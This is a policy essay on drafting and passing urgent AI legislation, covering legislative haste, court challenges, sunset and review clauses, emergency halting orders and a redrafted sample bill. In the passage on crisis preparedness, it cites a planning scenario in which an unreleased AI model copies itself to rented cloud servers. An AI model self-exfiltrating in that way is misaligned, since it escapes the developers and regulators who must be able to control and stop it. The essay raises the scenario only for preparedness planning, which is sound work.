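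Replacing a hurried law can create another rush for the people who have to follow it, and the replacement here is also running short of time. Mills reported in October that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's lawsuit and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on detailed rules on 26 October, barely two months before the law was due to apply. Business groups complained about the short time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

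### Australia's social media age limit

Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 passed even faster than the sample bill. The government introduced it on 21 November 2024. A Senate committee gave the public one day to comment and received about 15,000 submissions. It held a single hearing of about three hours and reported the next day. Both houses had approved the final text by 29 November, eight days after the bill was introduced.

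Parliament did delay the start of the ban itself until 10 December 2025, according to TechSpot's *Reddit tells Australian court it isn't a social media site* (2026). The government used the intervening year to test age-checking technology and decide which platforms to cover.

Australia's High Court heard two challenges to the country's social media ban for children on 3 and 4 November 2026. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) identified the challengers as Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group. They argue that the ban violates a freedom of political communication that Australian judges have found implied in the constitution. Reddit also says that it should not be on the list of restricted platforms.

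Reddit's reported arguments against Australia's social media ban concern the law's content, not its eight-day passage. Reddit's lawyer called the ban "ill thought out", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). But Australian courts, like British ones, generally don't review the ordinary process by which Parliament passes a bill, so poor preparation matters to the challenge mainly if it left the ban badly designed.

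The government's lawyers listed seven risks they linked to the design of social media, including addictive use, poor sleep and depression, according to Associated Press' *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026). They called the burden on political communication indirect and modest. Reuters' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026) reports that they also argued children can still view some content without an account. The judges have not set a date for their ruling.

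Many children have ignored the ban. Platforms had closed 5 million accounts by July 2026, but in research the government released in March, seven in ten underage children still had accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. ABC News also cited a study in which 85 percent of the 12- to 17-year-olds surveyed still used restricted platforms, though that figure is harder to interpret because 16- and 17-year-olds may legally have accounts.

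Haste may have contributed to the weak enforcement. In the bill's last days, the government added a privacy safeguard to win the opposition's support, barring platforms from demanding government identity documents. A longer committee stage could have examined how platforms would check ages without them. But the platforms had a full year to prepare, and the government's lawyer told the High Court that it was unclear whether the technology or the platforms were at fault.

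In June the Australian government said it was considering strengthening its hurried law. Colorado, by contrast, narrowed its law before it applied.

### How much haste explains

In these technology cases, legislators and officials changed or abandoned hurried measures more often than judges struck them down. New York's legislators replaced the RAISE Act, and the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. A court struck down California's election deepfake law, mainly because it was too broad.

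The government can also decline to enforce a law that the courts have upheld. After the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and repeatedly extended that instruction until a deal for TikTok's American business closed a year later.

In general, legislatures probably revise hurried laws more often than courts strike them down, because revision is much easier. A legislature can amend a law at any time and for any reason, while a court has to wait for a lawsuit, and many courts will not consider haste at all. The small number of defeats in court is therefore weak evidence of how well legislators made these laws.

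It is much harder to show that haste causes the revisions. Urgent bills often deal with unfamiliar problems, and laws on such problems might need revision even after a long debate. Urgent bills also often have strong public support, which could help a flawed law survive. The EU did not rush its original AI Act, but legislators still revised it before its strictest parts applied. Some AI laws may change quickly because the technology and the politics are changing quickly.

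A better study would compare fast and slow laws on the same subject, passed at about the same time, and record whether each revision fixed a mistake or changed the policy. Even then, the two groups would probably differ in other ways, because sponsors choose which bills to hurry.

Governors can also sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will revise it. Polis and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, both signed AI bills that they wanted legislators to change. If the sample bill passed on similar terms, a developer might gain more by lobbying over the revision than by suing, though neither would be likely to help a training run that the regulator had already suspended for 90 days.

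## Steps before the vote that protect an urgent AI bill

The sponsors of the sample bill could have avoided most of its legal problems without taking longer than nine days. Their main mistake was to hold the hearing on one text and then pass another. They also never wrote down why a regulator needed the power to suspend training. The steps in the table would fix both problems. The times are rough estimates for a legislature with experienced staff.

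| Step | Challenge it helps to answer | Time needed | When in the nine days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a statement of why the bill is urgent | The hurry had no good reason | A few hours | Day 1 |
| Keep the bill to one subject | Breach of a single-subject or germaneness rule | None | Day 1 |
| Invite written comments from anyone | Failure to involve the public | Three days | Days 1–4 |
| Hear experts and opponents | Too little deliberation; no evidence on milder measures | One day | Day 4 |
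| Publish a short evidence paper | Missing evidence in the EU; thin record in a rights case | Three or four days | Draft on day 3, final version on day 6 |
| Write findings for each major power | Thin record in a rights case | Half a day | Day 5 |
| Wait between the final text and the vote | Members could not read what they passed | Two or three days | Days 6–9 |
| Check the quorum and call the roll | Too few members were present | An hour, plus travel | Day 9 |

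Most of these steps can overlap, and only the wait has to come after the text is final. In a two-chamber legislature, nine days are enough only if both committees hear the evidence together and agree on one text. Even then, nine days would be too short for the EU's compulsory consultation and very tight in Colombia.

### Explaining the urgency

A good urgency statement contains a date. Sponsors could say in any week that AI is advancing quickly, so that doesn't explain why a bill must pass this week. They should say what happened, what is likely to happen next and when, and why the normal timetable would be too slow. For the sample bill, they might write that a developer will finish training a similar model in 16 days and that no existing law lets anyone stop it. They need to check both claims first, because anyone who challenges the law will check them too.

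The date also limits how much haste they can justify. If the run has 16 days left, a vote on the third day is hard to defend. In 2009 the House of Lords Constitution Committee recommended that ministers explain what they had done to give Parliament as much time as possible. It also wanted them to justify the speed separately for each part of a bill, which is probably more useful. The power to suspend training may be urgent, but rules on how developers document their training can usually wait for an ordinary bill.

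Removing the parts that can wait also keeps the bill to one subject. This takes no time but can lose votes. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) counted 45 sections in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, ranging from safety audits to AI lessons in schools. One sponsor accepted federal oversight in exchange for the other accepting limits on state laws. An emergency bill with only the safety provisions would lose the support of some people who had agreed to that trade.

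### The evidence paper and the findings

A full impact assessment takes months, but officials can write a useful ten-page paper in a few days. In its replies to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that the "analytical document" that replaces an impact assessment when a proposal is urgent must at least define the problem, describe the chosen measures, assess their main effects and check them against the EU's climate goals.

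That list leaves out alternatives, which judges in rights cases ask about most. Sponsors of an AI bill should add a comparison with milder measures, such as putting inspectors in the developer's offices or cutting the model off from the internet. It would also help to add what the groups that complained to the Ombudsman suggested, a statement of what officials don't know because nobody did a full assessment.

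An urgent bill's impact assessment has to be published before the vote. On Saturday 12 April 2025, the British Parliament took one day to pass an act that kept British Steel's blast furnaces running. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* (2025), the business department submitted its impact assessment on 3 November and published it the following January. The emergency explains why the department had no assessment in April, but not why it took nine more months to publish one. British judges would not strike down the act for this, but the EU's Court of Justice ignores evidence that legislators did not have when they voted.

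If the sponsors change the bill after the paper appears, they need to update the paper too, or they will repeat the mistake behind the EU's truck rule. A page on each new power would be enough.

Findings are statements, in the law itself or in a committee report, of the facts the legislature relied on. EU legislators put theirs in the preamble. A general finding that advanced AI is dangerous doesn't do much to justify any particular power, so drafters should write separate findings for each one:

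- what the incident showed about the danger
- how the power would reduce it
- which milder measures the legislature considered, and why it rejected them
- why it chose these limits, such as 90 days and not 30

Legislators need to make separate findings about the fine in the sample bill. For example, they might find that a developer could earn more by finishing the model than it would lose by paying a smaller fine.

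Judges do not have to accept the legislature's findings. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on an abortion procedure but noted that some of Congress's findings were wrong. It said courts keep an independent duty to review the facts when constitutional rights are at stake. Modest findings are therefore safer. "Officials could not establish in a week whether inspectors would notice such behavior in time" is much harder for a developer to disprove than "Inspection cannot work," and it still explains why the legislature chose to stop the run.

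### Comments and witnesses

The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025) gives six weeks as the shortest feasible consultation, except in exceptional circumstances. An emergency bill can't wait that long. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, proposed to the committee's 2009 inquiry that each government department keep a list of people to contact for quick advice. She also suggested urgent evidence sessions but did not want them to be compulsory. The committee urged the government to set up a way for outsiders and parliamentary committees to respond before a fast-track bill's first main debate.

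A standing list of people to consult saves time, but the department will tend to fill it with people it already knows, much as the European Commission consulted only farming organizations on its urgent farm subsidy changes. An open call for comments corrects some of this bias if staff can read the replies. Australia's one-day call on the social media ban drew thousands of them. Asking a few specific questions would make the replies easier to sort.

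The timing of the call matters as much as its length. The Commission now plans to rely mainly on calls for evidence at the start of its work, but the Ombudsman objected that people know little about the proposal at that stage. She wanted them to have a chance to comment after the Commission had worked out the details of its preferred option. The sample bill's sponsors could take comments on the first draft for three days, then on the final text while members wait to vote. They should also record which comment led to which amendment. In Kenya, whether a late change needs a new consultation could depend on that record.

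The bill's opponents should choose at least one witness. US House rules already let a committee's minority members call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. If the bill would stop a training run, the most useful opposing witness is an engineer who thinks a milder measure would work. The government can then answer the engineer's argument before the vote, while it can still change the bill.

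### Fixing the text before the vote

British bills normally wait at several points. The House of Lords Library's *Fast tracking legislation* lists the recommended gaps in the Lords:

- two weekends before the first main debate
- 14 days before the committee stage
- another 14 days after it, if the bill is long and complex
- three sitting days before the third reading

An emergency bill has to give up most of these, but sponsors should still leave time between the final text and the vote, because late changes to the text were the problem in most successful challenges over deliberation. Forty-eight hours would satisfy Hawaii's printing rule, and three full days would satisfy California's and New York's.

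If anyone changes the text during the waiting period, the period should restart, unless the change only corrects obvious errors. Without that rule, sponsors can publish a placeholder, wait, and replace it on the last evening. The rule also gives sponsors a reason to refuse late demands from their own side.

Some legislatures save time by taking a bill through both chambers at once. Britain did this in 1972, when it imposed direct rule on Northern Ireland. Sir Joseph Pilling, then an official, had to write speaking notes explaining why every proposed amendment was terrible, when the real reason for rejecting them was that an amended bill would not have passed in time for the minister to take over on Maundy Thursday. The Lords committee advised against using this procedure more often for fast-track bills. Joint hearings held before the text is final also save time, and they do less harm because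 members can still change the bill.

On the day of the vote, leaders should check that a majority is in the room and then call the roll. The order matters because in the Texas proxy-voting case, the roll call proved that most of the voting members were absent. California's constitution requires a roll-call vote on every bill. Bringing members back may take a day or more, so leaders should recall them when they publish the bill.

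### Two official checklists compared

The Lords committee wrote its list of questions for ministers who ask Parliament to hurry. The Ombudsman dealt with an earlier stage, when the Commission prepares a proposal.

| Issue | House of Lords Constitution Committee, 2009 | European Ombudsman, 2025 | Commission's reply, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for speed | Justify the speed for the bill and for each element | Define urgency and explain each exception | Lists four factors, including "political context" |
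| Who allowed the exception | Not covered | Record who asked, who agreed and why | Will record requests and the exceptions it grants |
| Evidence | Say whether anyone checked if existing law is enough | Publish the evidence with the proposal | Will publish within three months |
| Outside views | Say how far outsiders could influence the policy | Hold balanced consultations that meet minimum standards | Will rely mainly on early calls for evidence |
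| Legislators' time | Say how the government maximized it, and whether committees saw the bill | Not covered | Not covered |
| After the vote | Include sunset and review clauses, or explain why not | Not covered | Not covered |

An urgent AI bill needs both the Lords committee's questions and the Ombudsman's advice. A minister could answer all the committee's questions without publishing any evidence, and the Commission could follow all the Ombudsman's advice but still give members of the European Parliament only one night to read the proposal.

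Enforcement is stronger in the Lords. A rule from 1715 forbids the House to take two stages of a bill on the same day, so a government in a hurry must ask members to suspend the rule. The committee said it would recommend that members refuse if the minister's answers were inadequate. In the Commission, the commissioner responsible for simplifying EU law grants the exceptions, and the complainants objected that nobody else decides when that commissioner is also in charge of the proposal. The Ombudsman also noticed that the promise to keep records seems to cover requests from the Commission's departments, although the pressure to skip steps came from the top of the Commission in the three cases she investigated.

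### Preparing before a crisis

The quickest way to produce a decent emergency bill is to write most of it beforehand. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, could also serve as a draft for the next incident. If a House committee held hearings on it now, Congress would have a record to draw on later, as it did with TikTok.

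Sponsors can also borrow text that is already in force. Bullock found that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act copies some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that states are useful test beds and that building on their laws could speed up federal legislation. Borrowing works for rules on safety frameworks and incident reports, but none of the three state laws on frontier AI lets a regulator stop a training run, so the sample bill's main power would still be untested.

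A bill drafted in advance can fit the wrong crisis. Britain's planners ranked an influenza pandemic as the top risk from 2008 to 2020 and did not anticipate how people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that governments should work out what they would need in many different AI disasters instead of preparing for the most likely one. In one of the paper's scenarios, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials would ask who would detect this, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need to stop the model.

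Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of threat: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and concentration of power. They judged that existing institutions could improvise better against the first two. This result is very tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, with at most two ratings for each. The method could still help a legislature by revealing which legal powers are missing, so that drafters can prepare clauses in advance.

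*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's government is also planning for AI emergencies by extending its general framework for emergency prevention, warning, response and recovery to advanced AI. The prevention and warning parts still lack concrete mechanisms.

Building up expert staff takes longer than drafting a bill. Bullock thinks concerns about Anthropic's models took the government by surprise in June, so it had to improvise export controls under laws meant for other things. He argues that officials can't build the necessary expertise in days or even months. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, $100 million a year. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose more broadly that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the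 institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need later.

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can often agree to pay for more experts, but they are less likely to agree on standby powers. A vaguely worded standby power could also fail in court just when the government needs it. Bullock wants Congress to specify how the government would enforce the proposed safety audits, because judges have become skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into a statute.

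Incident reports could supply much of the evidence for an emergency bill. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. California keeps the reports confidential but may share them with legislators. Officials would also need a version they can publish to use the reports in court. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the EU's reporting duty has important limits and that similar incidents could go unreported there. A legislature that relies on these reports might therefore underestimate how often incidents occur.

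### Ritual and delay

Ministers can complete a checklist without thinking about it. The British government's notes on the 2025 steel bill went through 14 questions about fast-tracking. Baroness Laing, a member of the Lords committee, complained during the debate that two of the answers were empty (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Laing of Elderslie contributions to the Steel Industry*, 2025). The notes said that the bill had no sunset clause and needed no review, but gave no reasons. Parliament still passed the bill that day.

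Support for these safeguards can also depend on who is in power. In the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The Legislative Process* (2019), Baroness Smith of Basildon, then opposition leader in the Lords, was "quite staggered" that bills could go through the Commons without a proper impact assessment. By March 2026 she was Leader of the House of Lords, and in Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary Scrutiny* (2026) she confirmed that Parliament gets no formal notice when the government uses its urgent process to go ahead before independent scrutiny is complete.

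Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior official, defended written justifications in 2009 because they force civil servants to prepare a case that a minister can defend in public. The steel debate partly supports him, since Laing could point to the missing reasons within hours because the government had to answer a fixed list of questions. But the list changed nothing, because nobody was prepared to delay the bill over a bad answer. The answers are less likely to become a formality where a court will read them.

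Opponents can also use a checklist to delay a bill by demanding more witnesses or another round of comments. Fixed time limits prevent most of this, because the call for evidence closes on day 4 even if many people want more time. Legislators should also be careful about which steps they make legally binding. A long list of promises can give challengers more to complain about, as South Africa's Parliament found. A short binding rule on the final text, which a large majority can waive, seems safer than eight binding steps.

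### If there is time for only three steps

A legislature must take the steps its constitution requires, such as having a quorum or holding separate readings. Among other steps, allowing time between the final text and the vote matters most. It addresses the complaint that has most often succeeded in courts that review how legislatures deliberate, and it gives people a chance to catch mistakes, such as the oversized disclaimer required by California's election deepfake law.

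The second step is the evidence paper, which gives the reasons for urgency on its first page and has a short section on each major power the bill grants. For a bill in Congress, this paper would matter more than the wait, because federal judges ignore haste but may ask for evidence if the law burdens speech. The third step is an open call for comments on the final text, which adds almost no time because it can run during the wait. Someone must have the authority to reopen the text if a comment reveals a serious mistake, even though the wait would then start again.

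Together these three steps would take five to seven days, with three or four for the paper and then two or three for the wait. A hearing would be the most serious omission, since written comments can't replace questioning a witness, but the sample bill's two-hour hearing achieved little.

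## Clauses that help an urgent AI law last

No clause can make up for a missing quorum or a skipped reading. But sponsors can write an urgent law so that it grants less power, gives companies a quick way to object, and requires legislators to review it later. These clauses give judges less to object to and make mistakes easier for later legislators to fix, though each can backfire.

Many of the best examples come from this year's federal bills. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of their June discussion draft as a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Trahan had revised the bill, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and that the SAFE AI Act had grown from an outline into a discussion draft.

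### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then need a majority to keep the law, whereas opponents would otherwise need one to repeal it. A sunset can also help in court, because a government can more easily justify a temporary burden than a permanent one. If the law expires before judges rule, they may dismiss a request for an injunction as moot.

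The June draft put a sunset clause on both sides of its main bargain. The ban on state laws about AI development would have ended three years after enactment, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The federal transparency and audit duties would also have ended after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. A federal ban of this kind suspends state laws without repealing them, so California's SB 53 would probably have come back into force when the ban expired. Companies that wanted to keep the ban and safety groups that wanted to keep the duties would both have had a reason to negotiate a renewal.

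The three-year limit did not satisfy critics of the override such as Brad Carson, the president of ARI, who still called it a "generational mistake", Roll Call reported. Carson had some reason to doubt that the override would end after three years, because legislatures often renew temporary laws with little thought.

Congress set 16 of the USA PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, and then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. In Britain, the House of Commons had to decide every six months whether to keep the temporary parts of the Coronavirus Act 2020. At the first of these reviews, members debated for 90 minutes, could not amend anything, and voted 330 to 24 to continue. Israel's Knesset passed a one-year law in 2003 that stopped most Palestinians from the occupied territories from living in Israel with their Israeli spouses. It renewed the law repeatedly for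 18 years, until a renewal vote failed in 2021, and passed a new version the next year.

### What researchers say about temporary laws

In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás argued that legislators regulating a new technology often know too little to write permanent rules, and that a sunset clause lets them act now and correct the law once they know more. She also recommended experimental laws, which apply a rule to a limited group or area so that officials can compare the results. Critics say temporary laws make it harder for people to plan. Ranchordás replied that an outdated permanent law is not very predictable either, since the legislature may change it at any time, whereas a sunset clause states when the law is due to expire.

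Her argument depends on someone evaluating the law before it expires. Bar-Siman-Tov studied temporary laws in Israel for *Temporary Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* (2018). He found that the Knesset mostly failed to use them as experiments, because it rarely arranged for anyone to collect the evidence members would need at renewal. Israel's record alone can't show how other legislatures behave, but the British and American examples support a similar conclusion.

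Rebecca Kysar, an American tax scholar, raised a different objection in *Lasting Legislation* (2011). Each expiry date gives lobbyists another chance to win changes and legislators another chance to ask them for donations. Congress extended a research tax credit more than a dozen times between 1981 and 2015 before making it permanent. Large AI developers could afford to lobby over every renewal of a safety law, but most safety groups would find that much harder.

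Sunset clauses do sometimes force a real debate. The government collected Americans' phone records in bulk under one of the PATRIOT Act provisions that stayed temporary. After Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013, the approaching expiry date made Congress vote on it, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection. But it took a scandal as well as a deadline, since Congress had renewed the provision several times before the public knew how the government was using it.

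A sunset clause can also end a law that still has wide support. The US ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 after ten years because its supporters couldn't get a renewal through Congress. Opponents can also delay a renewal over a separate dispute. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. It lapsed in autumn 2025, and Congress revived it with a short extension. Roll Call reported that a long-term renewal had stalled partly because of objections to the federal cybersecurity agency.

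About two years seems a reasonable term for an emergency AI law. That gives officials time to use the power and report on it, and usually lets an election pass before the vote on renewal. The expiry date should fall in the middle of a session, because a law that expires in the last week of December will probably be renewed inside a spending bill. Sponsors should also specify what happens to existing orders and unpaid fines. Federal law generally preserves penalties incurred before a temporary statute expired, but other legislatures may need to write this into the law itself.

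### Mandatory reviews

A review clause requires someone to study the law by a certain date, but the law stays in force whatever they find. This makes a review clause safer than a sunset clause for a law that people rely on, but also easier to ignore.

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and to evaluate the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that. California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Under New York's amended RAISE Act, a new office in the state's financial regulator must report every year and can make rules.

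A review schedule can have little effect on when a law is revised. EU legislators passed the Digital Omnibus on AI three years before the AI Act's first full evaluation was due, and used it to ban a new practice even though the act already had a yearly process for considering bans. They had good reason to act sooner on sexual deepfakes, but a government that can revise the law whenever it likes may treat the official review as a formality.

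A review is more useful if the reviewer did not write or enforce the law, can see confidential files, and must report before a vote. Britain has had an independent reviewer of terrorism laws for decades, which is a better model than asking a ministry to review its own work. An emergency AI law could combine review and sunset clauses by requiring an independent report six months before the law expires. Legislators voting on renewal would then have evidence, which Bar-Siman-Tov found they usually lacked, though they could still ignore it.

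### Staged start dates

Sponsors can bring the urgent part of a law into force at once and delay the rest. This gives companies time to comply and regulators time to write rules, and it makes the law look more proportionate.

The AI Act applies in stages. According to the law firm Cooley, the bans applied from February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and most of the rest was due to apply in August 2026. Under the omnibus, some high-risk systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

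The delay gives opponents time to win a further delay, as happened with both the EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's AI Act. It can also encourage companies to launch early. According to Cooley, a company that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the new deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. A company with a doubtful product therefore has a reason to release it sooner and avoid significant design changes, even those that would make it safer.

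The SAFE AI Act would sensibly let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately but delay most other measures for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues called this delay "a very, very long wait" given how fast AI is advancing, and they are right that 18 months could cover several generations of models. But the regulator would first have to hire evaluators and write safety standards, and rules that took effect before the standards existed would repeat the EU's mistake. The sponsors could shorten the wait for duties that need little preparation, such as reporting incidents, and keep it for duties that depend on the standards.

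### Severability

A severability clause provides that if a court strikes down one part of a law, the rest survives. It helps when someone challenges a particular provision, such as a fine, but not when a defect affects the whole law, such as too few members being present for the vote.

When American federal courts strike down part of a statute, they presume that the rest survives, so leaving a severability clause out of a federal bill rarely does serious harm. The greater danger is that a court removes a safeguard and leaves the power it was meant to limit. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the attorney general cancel deportations but let either house of Congress reverse each decision. The justices struck down the reversal power because it bypassed the other house and the president. The law had a severability clause, so the attorney general's power survived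 without that check.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute, found a similar problem in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. That bill would have overridden state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and set federal duties in their place. If a court struck down the federal duties as compelled speech, the override could survive, leaving no rules at either level. The commentary attributed this risk to the lack of a severability clause, but an ordinary severability clause would make this outcome more likely. The bill needed a clause that would end the override if the duties were struck down. The problem is less pressing now that, according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three main bills overrides stronger state laws.

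The FRONTIER Act's emergency power raises the same drafting question. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes that power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This stops officials from stretching old statutes. But if a court struck down the power and left the exclusivity rule in place, the government would have less authority in an emergency than it has today. Sponsors should decide which clauses depend on each other and state this in the bill.

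### How much to delegate

A statute that sets out every detail may go out of date before anyone amends it. If legislators leave the details to a regulator instead, a company can argue that the regulator has gone beyond its authority, or that the legislature had no right to hand over so much power. Choosing between these approaches is especially hard in an urgent AI law, because legislators in a hurry know less about the details.

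Germany's Constitutional Court considered this problem in a 1978 case about a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar. The nuclear licensing law required all precautions necessary according to the state of science and technology. The judges accepted this open wording because a fixed list of precautions would have held back safety as knowledge improved. But they said the legislature itself must make the fundamental decisions, such as whether to allow nuclear power.

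A Michigan case had the opposite result. A 1945 law let the governor declare an emergency and issue "reasonable" orders to protect life and property. In October 2020, during the pandemic, the state's supreme court struck it down by four votes to three. The majority thought the law gave the governor far too much power, with no time limit and almost no standard for using it. If each order had expired after a set period, the outcome might have been different.

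Federal courts are more tolerant of delegation, asking only whether Congress gave the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court kept that test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A company would usually do better to argue that the agency misread its statute, especially since *Loper Bright*. EU legislators may delegate only non-essential parts of a law. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled rules on intercepting boats at sea because they involved political choices that belonged to the legislature.

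The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office described the rulemaking power in the July FRONTIER Act as "narrow". The SAFE AI Act would grant much broader power. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said it "is built to adapt as the technology changes", and the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies set, and keep to, limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Because the draft explicitly grants this power, a court would have less reason to doubt that Congress meant to grant it. A developer would instead ask what standard the center must use to choose a limit, so the sponsors should write that standard into the bill.

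Delegation also needs people to carry it out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the many rules and reporting systems that the July bill would have required a new office to produce within 180 days. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill appropriated no money for the office. An office in that position would probably miss its deadlines or issue poorly explained rules, which are easy to challenge as arbitrary.

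### Thresholds that officials can update

Most frontier AI laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, measured in arithmetic operations. This threshold is simple to check before training ends, but it becomes outdated. The EU chose 10²⁵ operations when very few models had reached that level, and the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by mid-2025. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

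| Law or bill | Threshold | Who can change it | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The Commission, up or down | Parliament or the Council can object |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The legislature, after yearly recommendations | A new bill has to pass |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 10²⁶ operations | A Commerce official, but only upward | Public comment, then a 180-day wait |

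The EU's version is the most flexible. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as risky, and a company whose model is above it can argue that the model isn't risky. Parliament and the Council have three months to block a change to the threshold and can extend that to six. They gave the Commission this power for five years, and it renews automatically unless one of them objects. Unlike with a normal sunset clause, the power doesn't lapse if lawmakers neglect to renew it, but it will almost certainly be renewed without review.

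California's approach is the safest in court because the legislature makes every change, but a new bill could take most of a year.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had a reason to allow only increases in the threshold, since an agency that can lower it can extend its own power to companies that Congress never meant to regulate. But the bill also required the official to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, which the official could not do. *Congress moves at tech pace* proposed reversing the power so that the official could lower the threshold. A better compromise would let a regulator move the threshold in either direction within a range set by the legislature, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁷.

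The July text also has a drafting slip in this clause. It lets the official raise the computing threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 uses numbers, and the definition is in paragraph 12. The letter "l" is the twelfth in the alphabet, so someone probably changed the definitions from letters to numbers and forgot to update the cross-references. A judge would almost certainly read the clause as the sponsors intended. But the bill contains this error even after seven weeks of revision following the discussion draft, and a bill written in nine days would probably contain worse ones.

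### Prompt hearings and short orders

The strip-mining law in *Hodel* survived because it offered a prompt hearing. It gave officials five days to answer a request for temporary relief.

The July FRONTIER Act is more detailed on this point than most emergency laws, but slower. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That roughly means a risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The order would last at most 45 days. A developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew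 it only after a new finding.

So a developer that asked on the tenth day could wait until day 40 for an answer. No court could review the evidence until a final order replaced the provisional one, although the developer could argue before then that the law itself was unconstitutional. A provisional and a final order together could stop a training run for 135 days, compared with 90 under the sample bill. A developer could fairly argue that this process is too slow, especially since the Secretary could appoint the hearing officer.

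With a faster hearing, the regulator may have only a few pages of evidence on day five, and some of it could be classified or useful to attackers. If the law cancels an order whenever the regulator misses a deadline, a scheduling mistake could allow a dangerous run to restart. The deadline should apply to a first, limited hearing on whether there is enough evidence to keep the order in place for now. A full hearing can follow, and a court should be able to step in at any point.

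Good emergency clauses also specify how an order ends. The FRONTIER Act would require each order to state the conditions for lifting it, and would require the Secretary to lift it once the developer meets them. That gives the developer a reason to fix the problem instead of suing. The bill would also bar the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order over the same conduct unless the facts are materially different, much as courts in India and Italy stopped governments from reissuing decrees.

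### Turning interim rules into permanent ones

An emergency law usually needs some rules at once, such as how a developer reports that it has stopped training. The legislature can let the regulator issue these rules without taking comments first, but make them expire unless the regulator later takes comments and replaces them. GAO found that agencies never finalized more than half of the large interim rules it studied, and the expiry condition would prevent this.

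California has a general system of this kind. An emergency regulation there expires after 180 days unless the agency completes the normal process, and the agency can usually readopt it only twice, for 90 days each time. The July FRONTIER Act has no such limit. It requires officials to follow the APA's rulemaking section, but that section includes the good cause exception. An agency rushing to meet the Act's 180-day deadlines could therefore try to issue interim rules and leave them in place.

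If the deadline is too short, the protection disappears while people still need it. Under the federal workplace safety law, OSHA should replace an emergency standard with a permanent one within six months. In June 2021 OSHA issued an emergency standard to protect health workers from Covid-19. It couldn't finish the permanent standard in time, and withdrew most of the emergency one that December as the Omicron variant spread. Nine months, with one extension for a stated reason, would be more realistic for AI rules that a new office has to write.

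### The sample bill redrafted

The redraft keeps the bill's main power, to suspend a frontier training run for up to 90 days, but divides the 90 days into shorter periods. It assumes the sponsors have also published their evidence and given members time to read the final text. A legislature could reasonably change the numbers, and the compute range in particular needs expert advice.

| Original feature | Risk | New wording in summary | What risk remains |
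|---|---|---|---|
| A 40-page text covers everything | Members cannot read it, and errors slip through | Keep only the suspension power and the clauses it needs; leave other duties to an ordinary bill | Members may still have too little time, and no clause can cure that |
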